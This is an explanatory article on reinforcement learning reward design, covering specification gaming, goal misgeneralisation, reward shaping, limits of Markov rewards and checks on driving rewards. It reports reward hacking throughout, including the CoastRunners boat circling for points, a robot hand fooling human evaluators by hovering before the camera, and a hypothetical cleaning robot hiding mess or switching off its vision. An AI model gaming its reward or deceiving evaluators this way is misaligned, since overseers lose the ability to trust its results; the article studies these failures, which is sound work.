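# Hand-written reward functions and the problem of predicting how trained agents behave in new situations

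## What a reward function is and how a trained agent can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions bring it a high score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, more recently, to train large language models. The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. A person supplies the score through a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number, its reward, after each step or at the end of a task. Training then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. However, the agent may earn a high score through behaviour that the person did not want. It may also behave well in training but differently in a situation that never occurred there.

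### How an agent learns from reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares an agent's training to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct angle of the handlebars. The child tries something, wobbles or falls, and adjusts. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, uses examples labeled with the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives only a number, the reward, which may arrive long after the decision that earned it. The agent's actions also determine which situations it meets next, so its training data change as its behavior changes.

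At each step, the agent observes its situation (textbooks call this the state), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. A run from start to finish is called an episode, and the sequence of situations and actions in it is called a trajectory.

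What training maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, averaged over whatever chance there is in the environment. Later rewards often count for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In an exercise by Bista, an agent receives rewards of 2, 0 and 5 over three steps, with a discount factor γ of 0.5. The return is 2 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 5) = 3.25. If the agent could instead earn 3 at once and nothing afterwards, its return would be 3, so training would favour the slower course. With γ = 0.4, the slower course would return 2 + (0.16 × 5) = 2.8, and training would favour the immediate 3. The discount factor is therefore part of what the designer specifies, and a small change in it can change which behaviour is best even when the rewards stay the same.

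The same textbook gives the example of a drone that works as a flying phone mast and faces this kind of choice when its battery is low. It can stay above a crowd of users and earn a high reward now, or leave to recharge, which lowers its reward at first but may earn more later. An agent that maximized only the next reward would stay until the battery ran out.

### Where the reward comes from

The designer of a reward function has to decide which outcomes are better, because nothing in an environment such as a maze or an office marks them as better, and the learning algorithm will try to increase whatever number it receives. For some tasks the choice of reward is obvious: 1 for a win at chess, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, or −1 for every step that a robot spends inside a maze. The field works on an assumption known as the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as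 maximising the expected sum of such numbers. Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists for a household robot, the designer still has to work out what it is.

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The proxy reward is the reward function the designer wrote for training, which stands in for the true objective. The reward is misspecified when the two rank behaviours differently.

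A hand-written reward is one that a person specified as a formula or a program. This includes automatic tests, such as a script that compares a language model's answer with the known solution of a mathematics problem or runs the model's code against a set of unit tests.

The main alternative is to learn the reward from human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, or pairs of short clips of behaviour, and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and use its output as the reward. This approach is attractive because people can often recognise a good result that they could not define, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. They also describe how a learned reward can fail. Human evaluators watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and judged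 whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, traces many such failures to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from people's judgements of answers that an earlier policy produced. Training then moves the policy towards different kinds of answers, about which the reward model has little evidence. If longer answers were usually better among those that people judged, the reward model may score length highly, and the policy then drifts towards needlessly long, less useful answers. Learning the reward therefore does not remove the gap between proxy and true objective, though it changes who makes the mistake and where one would look for it. A hand-written reward has the advantage that anyone can read the rule.

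### The CoastRunners boat race

A well-known failure of a hand-written reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that the lab's researchers had trained to play it. Most players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

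The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared a while after a boat knocked them over. It learned to steer in a wide circle, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. While doing this, it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and drove against the direction of the race. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

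The formula for the return shows why a loop like this is attractive. A reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that could follow such a loop would turn down a reward of 9 for ending the episode, even if the finishing line were one step away. The lagoon makes a loop possible because its three targets don't run out, unlike the targets along the route.

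The learning process worked correctly. The agent did what its training rewarded, and did it better than people could. OpenAI had also included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, and the boat scored very well on it. Someone had to watch the boat to see that it was not racing, because the score did not show this.

Accounts of the case differ on where the points for targets came from. Krakovna and colleagues treat them as reward shaping, which means extra rewards for intermediate steps, added to make learning faster. According to OpenAI, the scoring was already part of the game. The game's developers had written it for human players, most of whom would try to finish the race whatever the targets were worth, so the scoring rule did not need to reward finishing. Clark and Amodei thought that demonstrations by human players, or even a very small amount of human feedback, might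 have kept the agent out of the lagoon. They also concluded that designers who cannot capture exactly what they want end up using "imperfect but easily measured proxies", though they added that this often works well.

Earlier the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had used the term reward hacking for this behaviour, in which the written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward when the office contains no mess. The robot might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who would point out more mess.

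The other common term, specification gaming, spread through a public list of cases that Victoria Krakovna began in 2018. The list had 30 entries at first and about 60 by the time of the DeepMind post. That post defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is the usual term when the specification is a reward, and the two terms are close enough in meaning to be used interchangeably here. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes reward hacking as performing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one.

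Whether a surprising solution counts as hacking depends entirely on the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues compare such cases with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move was also an unforeseen way to get a high reward, but it was welcome. They concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. A researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works would also welcome the boat's behavior in the lagoon, because it shows that the algorithm can find a high reward.

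### Three faults that look alike

Someone watching a boat go in circles cannot tell what went wrong, because at least three faults could cause this behavior, and they require different fixes.

The reward may be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues give the everyday example of a school that wants pupils to learn but rewards them for correct homework. The pupils then have a reason to copy from each other, and can get high marks without learning. The reward in CoastRunners had the same fault. More training will not fix this, because the harmful result would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data, as Amodei and colleagues point out. A better algorithm may even make matters worse by finding a loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

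The reward function may be right even though the agent has not learned to maximise it. For example, a CoastRunners agent rewarded only for crossing the finishing line might never reach it by chance. It would then earn no reward whatever it did, so the learning algorithm would have no basis for treating circling as worse than anything else. In this kind of failure the return is low, and more practice or a better learning method can help.

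An agent can also go wrong when the reward is right. It earns a high return in training, then does something else in an unseen situation, one that did not occur in training. Similarly, a pedestrian from Paris who steps off a kerb in London tends to look left first. The habit works in Paris, where the nearest cars come from the left, so the pedestrian had no reason to learn there that it might fail elsewhere. A boat trained only on courses that bend to the left might finish all of them, then circle in the first lagoon it meets on a new course. In an unseen situation, an agent may simply break down, or it may competently pursue an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the second failure from the first and regard it as potentially much worse.

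We can distinguish a wrong reward function from a failure in new situations by asking how the reward function would score the agent's behavior in the new situation. Suppose the boat goes in circles on a new course. If the reward function would give circling a low score there, the reward function was right and the learned policy did not carry over. If it would give circling a high score, the reward function was wrong all along, and the error just didn't show up on the training courses.

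Amodei and colleagues classify these faults differently. They group poor learning and failure in new surroundings together, as cases where the objective is correct but the training data or model is inadequate. They have a separate category for objectives that a designer can evaluate but cannot practically evaluate often. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then also generalise badly from it, in which case correcting the reward fixes only part of the problem.

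### Two claims to test

People who work with these systems often make two claims about them. One is that hand-written rewards may not yield the intended behaviour. One example, such as the boat, is enough to prove this, and no number of well-behaved agents could refute it. A stronger, testable version is that designers who write a reward with ordinary care, for a task they care about, will often get an agent that earns a high return but does badly on the task metric, and that no check before training will reliably reveal the problem. The task metric is a separate measure of success, such as the boat's finishing position, that the designer uses to judge the trained agent.

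This claim would be doubtful if researchers took a broad set of tasks, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and found that return and the task metric nearly always rose together. It would also be doubtful if someone produced a check that caught most bad rewards in advance. The list of 60 cases cannot settle the matter by itself because it leaves out the rewards that worked, so it does not show how often rewards fail. It does answer the objection that each loophole is easy to close once seen, because there are a great many loopholes and a designer has to close them before seeing them.

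The other claim is that no systematic method predicts how a trained agent will behave in unseen situations. Brown and Young (2026) make nearly the same claim in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, that the field lacks a principled understanding of how agents will generalise on the basis of their training history. A method here means a procedure that someone else could follow. It may use the training history of the agent or of similar agents, and their behaviour in training situations. It may not run the agent in the new situation and report what happened, because that is testing. It must predict what the agent will do, or the probability that it will do it, and its predictions must be more accurate than simple guesses on agents and situations that were not used to build it.

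Both claims also need a threshold, fixed beforehand, for what counts as doing badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that an early definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to receive low reward but never formally defines how low.

A single working method would refute the second claim, at least for the kind of agent it covers, and Brown and Young offer a candidate. They trained agents in small mazes to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then gave the agents pairs of objects that they had not met together in training. They compared how often each agent chose each object with the predictions of a simple model of its training history. They report strong predictive accuracy, including for kinds of training that they had not used to fit the model. This makes the claim doubtful for agents in small coloured mazes. But the claim matters most for agents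 with a much wider range of possible behaviour than an 8-by-8 maze with two objects allows.

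## Writing a reward: outcomes, hints and weights

A designer writing a reward has to decide which events earn it, how to measure them and how much weight to give each. The designer also sets the discount factor and the rule that ends an episode. Any of these choices can change which behaviour earns the highest return.

### Paying for the outcome or for the steps

The simplest reward depends only on the result, such as a win in a game or, in an example from the reference entry *Reward Shaping*, the profit in a financial problem. Such a reward is easy to interpret. If the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, the expected return is the probability of winning. If the reward is −1 for every step until the agent exits a maze, the expected return is the negative of the average number of steps it takes to exit.

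In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives designers the rule "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and a maze shows why. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every move towards the exit and 0 for other moves. An agent that steps back and forth then collects more reward than one that leaves. If the designer instead gives a penalty of 1 for every move that does not lead towards the exit, the agent can avoid all penalties by taking a shortest path, but the designer has to know which moves lead towards the exit from every square. If someone moves the exit, or the designer has misread the map, the penalties will steer the agent the wrong way.

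An agent trained with an outcome reward may never earn it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The agent earned 1 when it succeeded and 0 otherwise. This reward was enough when the team trained grasping and stacking separately, with the brick already in the gripper for stacking. On the full task the agent made no progress, because random movements were very unlikely to end with one brick on top of the other.

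The team then rewarded intermediate steps. When the agent received 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, it learned to grasp, but slowly. When it also received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, it learned to grasp sooner but still did not stack. It learned the whole task only when the team added reward terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached its place on top of the other brick. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

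Such hints are usually called reward shaping, a term from animal training. With shaping, the reward function has to help the agent learn efficiently as well as capture what people intend. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asks how one function can do both and concludes that no universal solution exists. A bicycle experiment from 1998 shows how these goals can conflict.

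### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their account of the first experiments, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent earned reward for progress towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. It circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

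Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. The designer adds a hint of 3 points for every move towards the goal. A lap is three moves towards the goal and three back. There is no discounting.

| Reward | One lap | Straight ride to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | −6 | 97 |
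| 3 points for each move towards the goal | +3 | 106 |
| The same hint, with a charge of 3 for each move away | −6 | 106 |

With the hint alone, the three moves forward earn 3 × (−1 + 3) = 6 points and the three moves back lose 3, so the agent gains 3 points per lap. The number of laps is unlimited, so the agent can always score more by putting off the goal. With the added penalty for moving back, the three moves back score 3 × (−1 − 3) = −12, and the lap totals −6, the same as before the designer added any hints. Riding straight to the goal still earns the 3-point bonus at each step.

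### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general form of this repair. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the situation is to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds this to its reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, this rule gives the penalty for moving away if the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ = 1.

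To see why the hints are harmless, add them up along a trajectory that passes through the situations s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. Discounting multiplies the second hint by γ and the third by γ²:

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₃) − γΦ(s₂)] + [γ³Φ(s₄) − γ²Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

The potentials of the situations in the middle cancel, leaving only those of the first and last, however long the trajectory is. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the last one disappears too. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks it towards zero. The hints then add −Φ(s₁) to the return of every trajectory that starts in s₁. This amount is the same for all policies, so the hints don't change which policy is best.

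Klassen gives the proof for a single decision. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's expected return if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The hints change this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of the actions does not change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy within a point of the best under the shaped reward is also within a point of the best under the original reward.

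The ideal potential is the best return available from each situation. With that potential, the agent could pick the right action by looking only at its next reward. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so designers use a rough estimate, such as the negative distance to the goal.

Suppose an episode ends when the bicycle reaches the goal or falls over. If every ending has a potential of zero, a fall cancels whatever the agent collected from the hints on the way. If the designer instead leaves a high potential on places near the goal even after a fall, the hints no longer cancel, and falling near the goal earns more than falling at the start.

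Under the theorem, potential-based hints preserve the best policy of the original reward, even when that reward is wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward came from a sensor that counted the squares without visible dirt, while the true objective was to deliver dirt to the bin. The agent could also raise the count by laying a rug over the dirt. Osei first ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt and averaged 24.0 on the sensor's count. The other carried it to the bin and averaged 23.9, so the proxy reward did not favor delivering the dirt over hiding it. An agent trained on this reward with potential-based hints scored 23 on the count and 0 on the true objective. This was one agent on one layout, but it is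 enough to show that potential-based hints do not repair a bad reward.

The theorem also does not cover an agent that has not finished learning. If the goal is behind a long wall and the potential is based on straight-line distance, the agent earns reward for approaching the wall and loses reward on the first part of the detour around it. The best policy still takes the detour, but an agent halfway through training may be stuck at the wall. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent stores a separate value for every situation. A neural network instead uses the same weights to estimate values for many situations, so a change in the reward can affect what it learns in ways that the proof does not address.

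*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary and potential-based reward shaping on a humanoid robot. It reports that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive to the scale of its reward terms, which leaves the designer with less to tune.

Designers can also make an outcome reward easier to reach without adding hints. Popov and colleagues started some training episodes partway through the stacking task, using situations from the runs of an agent that could already do it. A reward of 1 for a finished stack was then enough, and every agent learned the task within a million steps. Robohub's *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* describes a similar approach for a robot that has to place a ring on a peg. Penalising the ring's distance from the bottom of the peg led to unwanted behaviour, so the researchers kept the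 outcome reward and had a program choose the starting positions. This works because even an untrained agent sometimes succeeds when it starts close to the goal. Changing the starting positions adds no reward that the agent could collect by circling, but someone must be able to place the agent in those positions, which is easier in a simulator than with a real robot.

Knox recommends that designers who use hints write them as a separate function and plot the return with and without them during training. If the return with hints rises while the return without them falls, the hints are training the agent toward the wrong behavior. Published rewards for self-driving cars rarely separate hints from the rest of the reward.

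### Choosing what to measure

The brick-stacking experiment also produced a well-known example of a badly chosen quantity. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted the agent to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block. The agent collected the reward by turning the red block upside down on the table, which also raised its bottom face.

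Popov and colleagues describe the fault as an error in the reward for grasping, which the program calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. The agent received their final reward when the brick was 3 cm above the table, because the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But height is not evidence of a grasp if the program measures a part of the brick that a flip can raise.

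The two accounts differ on whether the fault was in the outcome or in a hint, and this affects the remedy. If the bad measurement was only a hint, the designers could have made it potential-based. Any reward for the flip would then have cancelled out later, and stacking would have remained the best policy. If the measurement defined success, changing the hints would not have helped, and the designers had to describe a stacked block more fully. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block, but they warn that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

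A better sensor sometimes helps more than a longer definition of success. To decide whether the bricks were stacked, Popov and colleagues had to check one brick's position in a coordinate system that moved with the other. They note that on a real robot, a contact sensor on the lower brick could replace this check.

### Weights, discounting and the end of an episode

When a reward has several parts, their weights determine how much of one makes up for another. One published reward for driving through an intersection, which Knox reproduces, subtracts 0.01 for every step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A collision therefore subtracts as much as 1,000 steps of delay, or as much as ten successful crossings add. The designer may not have intended this trade-off, but training will use it. The training program can also change the weights, because some programs limit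 every reward to a fixed range. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the program limits rewards to the range from −1 to 1, a collision subtracts only as much as an arrival adds.

Knox suggests choosing the smallest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, finding a version of each that can be summed over the steps of an episode, and combining them in a weighted sum. Knox offers this only as a sketch to start from, because the field has no established best practice. Most designers set the weights by training an agent, watching it and adjusting them.

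An agent can fail to learn the right policy even when the weights favour it. Popov and colleagues found that one agent would not stack the brick, because it would stop earning the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. Under their final weights, holding the brick for all 150 steps of an episode earned at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 from the grasping reward. Stacking it after 50 steps earned about 100, so the best policy was to stack. But an agent that has just learned to hold a brick will usually drop it when it first tries to let go. It then loses 0.25 for each remaining step and has no reason to try again.

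The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead consequences matter. Autonomous driving programs often work in steps of a tenth of a second. Knox calculates that with steps of this length, a reward loses nine-tenths of its value when it is 2.2 seconds away if γ = 0.9, 23 seconds away if γ = 0.99, and nearly four minutes away if γ = 0.999. Although 0.99 looks close to no discounting, an agent with that value would give almost no weight to a traffic jam that it will reach in a minute.

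For tasks that end, Knox recommends defining the return without discounting. In tasks that go on forever, discounting keeps the return finite. Many learning algorithms also apply their own discount factor, usually 0.99 or less, to make training more stable. The trained agent may therefore give too little weight to distant rewards, even if the designer's reward function counts them in full.

The rule that ends an episode can also change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes the best policy, but adding the same amount to every step's reward is safe only if all trajectories have the same length. In the maze with a penalty of 1 per step, adding 2 to every reward turns the penalty into a reward of 1 per step, and the best policy is then never to leave. A penalty for each step has the opposite effect, because it makes any ending attractive, including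 a bad one. Suppose a drive needs 30 more steps with a penalty of 1 each, arriving earns nothing extra, and a crash carries a penalty of 20 and ends the episode. Crashing then gives a higher total reward (−20) than finishing the drive (−30).

Training programs also stop episodes for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a time limit. Knox advises that the learning algorithm should then include an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. When the task itself ends, the algorithm should count later rewards as zero.

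### Tasks that no reward can express

The advice so far assumes that a correct reward exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no correct Markov reward. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current situation, its action and the situation that follows. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards.

Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. The robot's situation is its position on the grid, and four policies are acceptable: always north, always east, always south and always west. If a reward makes all four the best possible, then going north and going east are both best actions on every square. The same reward must also make zigzags best, because a robot that goes north on one square and east on the next takes a best action each time.

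*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies under some Markov reward if and only if the designer could describe it by listing the permitted actions for each situation and letting the agent choose freely among them. Given such a list, the designer can simply assign a reward of 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others. The condition rules out a Markov reward for which the only best policy is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

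A single policy with one fixed action for each situation always passes this test. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for any other. But a designer who could write this reward would already know the right action in every situation, and would not need to train an agent to find it.

To see whether impossible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four situations and three actions, and checked each set for a suitable reward. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The problem therefore also occurs outside specially built examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or reports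 that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour, which nobody has for a household robot.

The usual reply is to include more information in the situation. If the grid robot's situation includes the direction of its first move as well as its position, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward for every later move in a different direction. Only straight paths then avoid the penalty. The task has not changed, but the reward can now depend on the part of the past that matters.

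Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what this reply requires in general. They describe a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a Markov reward can express the goal exactly when the preference meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
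- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor, the discount for that step.

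The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that a suitable reward function exists if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer gives each history a value and sets the reward at each step to the change in value. The fifth condition makes it possible for the reward to depend only on the latest step. Tasks like the grid robot's violate this condition, because whether going east is good depends on the previous move. Adding the whole history to the situation solves this problem, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that an agent could hardly learn from such a reward. A designer therefore has to find the small piece of memory that the task needs.

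Extra memory does not help with every goal. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while breaking no more than one parcel in 100 on average. If its fast route breaks two in 100, a slow, safe route is better. Now suppose the robot uses a third route, which breaks nothing, for half of its deliveries. It can use the fast route for the other half and still average one broken parcel in 100, so the fast route is now better than the slow one. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on an average can also violate continuity.

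*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that completeness rules out holding two values without being able to rank them, and that continuity rules out refusing to trade any amount of one value for another. Anyone who writes a single reward has to give up both positions, and should at least know this.

These limits explain few of the familiar failures. The bicycle's designers could have rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, and the brick's designers eventually wrote a reward that worked. A suitable reward existed in both cases, and the difficulty was finding it. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that is correct in all of them. This result matters more in practice, because a designer who does not know where the agent will work may be looking for a reward that does not exist.

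## Checking a reward before any training

A reward function is a formula, so a designer can calculate the reward for any run without training an agent. Training takes a lot of computation, and the behavior it produces, good or bad, does not prove whether the reward is right, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

### Eight sanity checks

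Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out eight checks that a designer can work through:

1. Look for shaping. Mark every term that rewards a way of acting instead of an outcome. Each one needs a method known to be safe, such as potential-based hints, or a good argument that it does no harm.
2. Compare two trajectories. Choose a pair about which nearly everyone would agree, calculate both returns, and see whether the better trajectory has the higher one.
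3. Find the accepted risk. Work out how likely failure must be before a risky course earns less than doing nothing, and compare this with the risk that people accept.
4. Look for loopholes. Train an agent and watch for unwanted habits. Calculate the return of a run that contains the habit, then of the same run with the habit edited out. If the worse run earns more, there is probably a loophole.
5. List missing outcomes. A reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out, such as the comfort of passengers.
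6. Look for double counting. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car.
7. Ask where the weights came from. If the designer tuned them by trial and error, they may suit only one algorithm and one test environment.
8. Write out the whole problem, including the discount factor, the rule that ends an episode and the length of a time step.

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is a reason to look more closely. Only the loophole check needs a trained agent, and even its calculation can be done on an imagined run. Before training began on CoastRunners, someone who had thought of the lagoon could have compared the score for circling there with the score for finishing the race.

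### What the checks found in driving research

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every such paper they had found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They did not pick papers because something had gone wrong, so their survey, unlike Krakovna's list of gaming cases, can show how common a fault is, at least in one field.

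Thirteen of the 19 used shaping, and another two arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, to avoid changing lanes or to steer straight at all times. These behaviours are bad driving in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

The team studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one fully described the problem its agent had to solve, so the team usually wrote to the papers' authors. Eight of the ten papers used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping hints from the true reward.

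For the second check, the team compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate nine of the ten rewards for both cases, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

Cars trained on the seven rewards did not necessarily learn to crash. A completed trip may still earn the most, in which case an agent that can complete the trip will do so. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the danger with three outcomes, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and appears to work. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. If A is a completed trip, B is staying parked and C is a crash, the car would seem well trained until it met a road it could not drive safely, where it would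 crash rather than stay parked.

### Indifference points

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. The third check measures this with the continuity condition from the theory of rational choice. Let p be the probability of completing the trip in a gamble that is exactly as good as staying parked. This p is the indifference point:

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

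Suppose the reward is 1 per kilometre on a 10 km trip, with a penalty of c for a crash. Completing the trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and crashing halfway returns 5 − c. If c = 3, crashing halfway returns 2, which is more than staying parked, so this reward fails the second check.

When c is above 5, parking beats the crash, and the equation gives

p / (1 − p) = (c − 5) / 10

At this number of completed trips per crash, driving earns the same reward as parking. The completed trips cover c − 5 km and the trip that ends in a crash covers another 5 km, so the break-even rate is one crash every c km. With c = 105, ten completed trips earn 100 and the crash loses 100, over a total of 105 km. A car that crashed once every 110 km would earn more by driving than by staying parked.

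Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with police-reported crash rates in the United States. As a very low standard, they took the crash rate of drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for those over the legal alcohol limit. Even the strictest reward allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times as high as this standard. The comparison is rough, and one of the rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety does not apply, but the gap is too large to be explained by rough estimates.

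The obvious remedy is a much larger crash penalty. To tolerate only one crash per million kilometres, the reward in the example would need c = 1,000,000. The usual objection is that the agent would then learn not to move. Even with c = 105, a beginner that crashes every 2 km gains 2 and loses 105 per crash, so it scores much better by staying parked. It then gets no practice and never becomes good enough to score higher by driving.

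Knox and colleagues reply that the beginner is right not to drive, and that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest either starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the last stage of training uses the true reward. This answers the objection in principle, but they did not train an agent this way and list such a demonstration as future work.

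### Comparing the reward with a person's ranking

A single pair of trajectories can reveal a fault but cannot measure how well a reward matches what someone wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the designer ranks the same trajectories by their return. The coefficient is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

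(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for exactly opposite rankings.

In one of the paper's examples, a completed drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option has a 90 percent chance of completing the drive and a 10 percent chance of crashing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. A person would probably rank it below. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Every pair counts equally, so a trivial disagreement would give the same score as this one about the risk of crashing. A designer therefore needs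 to see which pairs disagree as well as the score.

Computing the coefficient does not require a formula for the true objective, but someone has to supply trajectories to rank. If these all come from one part of the environment, the score may miss faults elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues took their trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, and suggested human demonstrations as another source. In the small grid world they tested, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200. Potential-based hints do not affect the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation.

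Eleven people who work with reinforcement learning then chose between pairs of reward functions for this grid world, in which an agent has to eat and drink to avoid hunger. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for an expert's. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65 percent of cases with only the two formulas and the ranking, 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 percent with an added chart of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort. They seemed to decide faster, but the difference was not statistically significant and left out the time needed to produce a ranking. Because the ranking came from the task metric itself, the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but not how well it works when a real expert makes mistakes.

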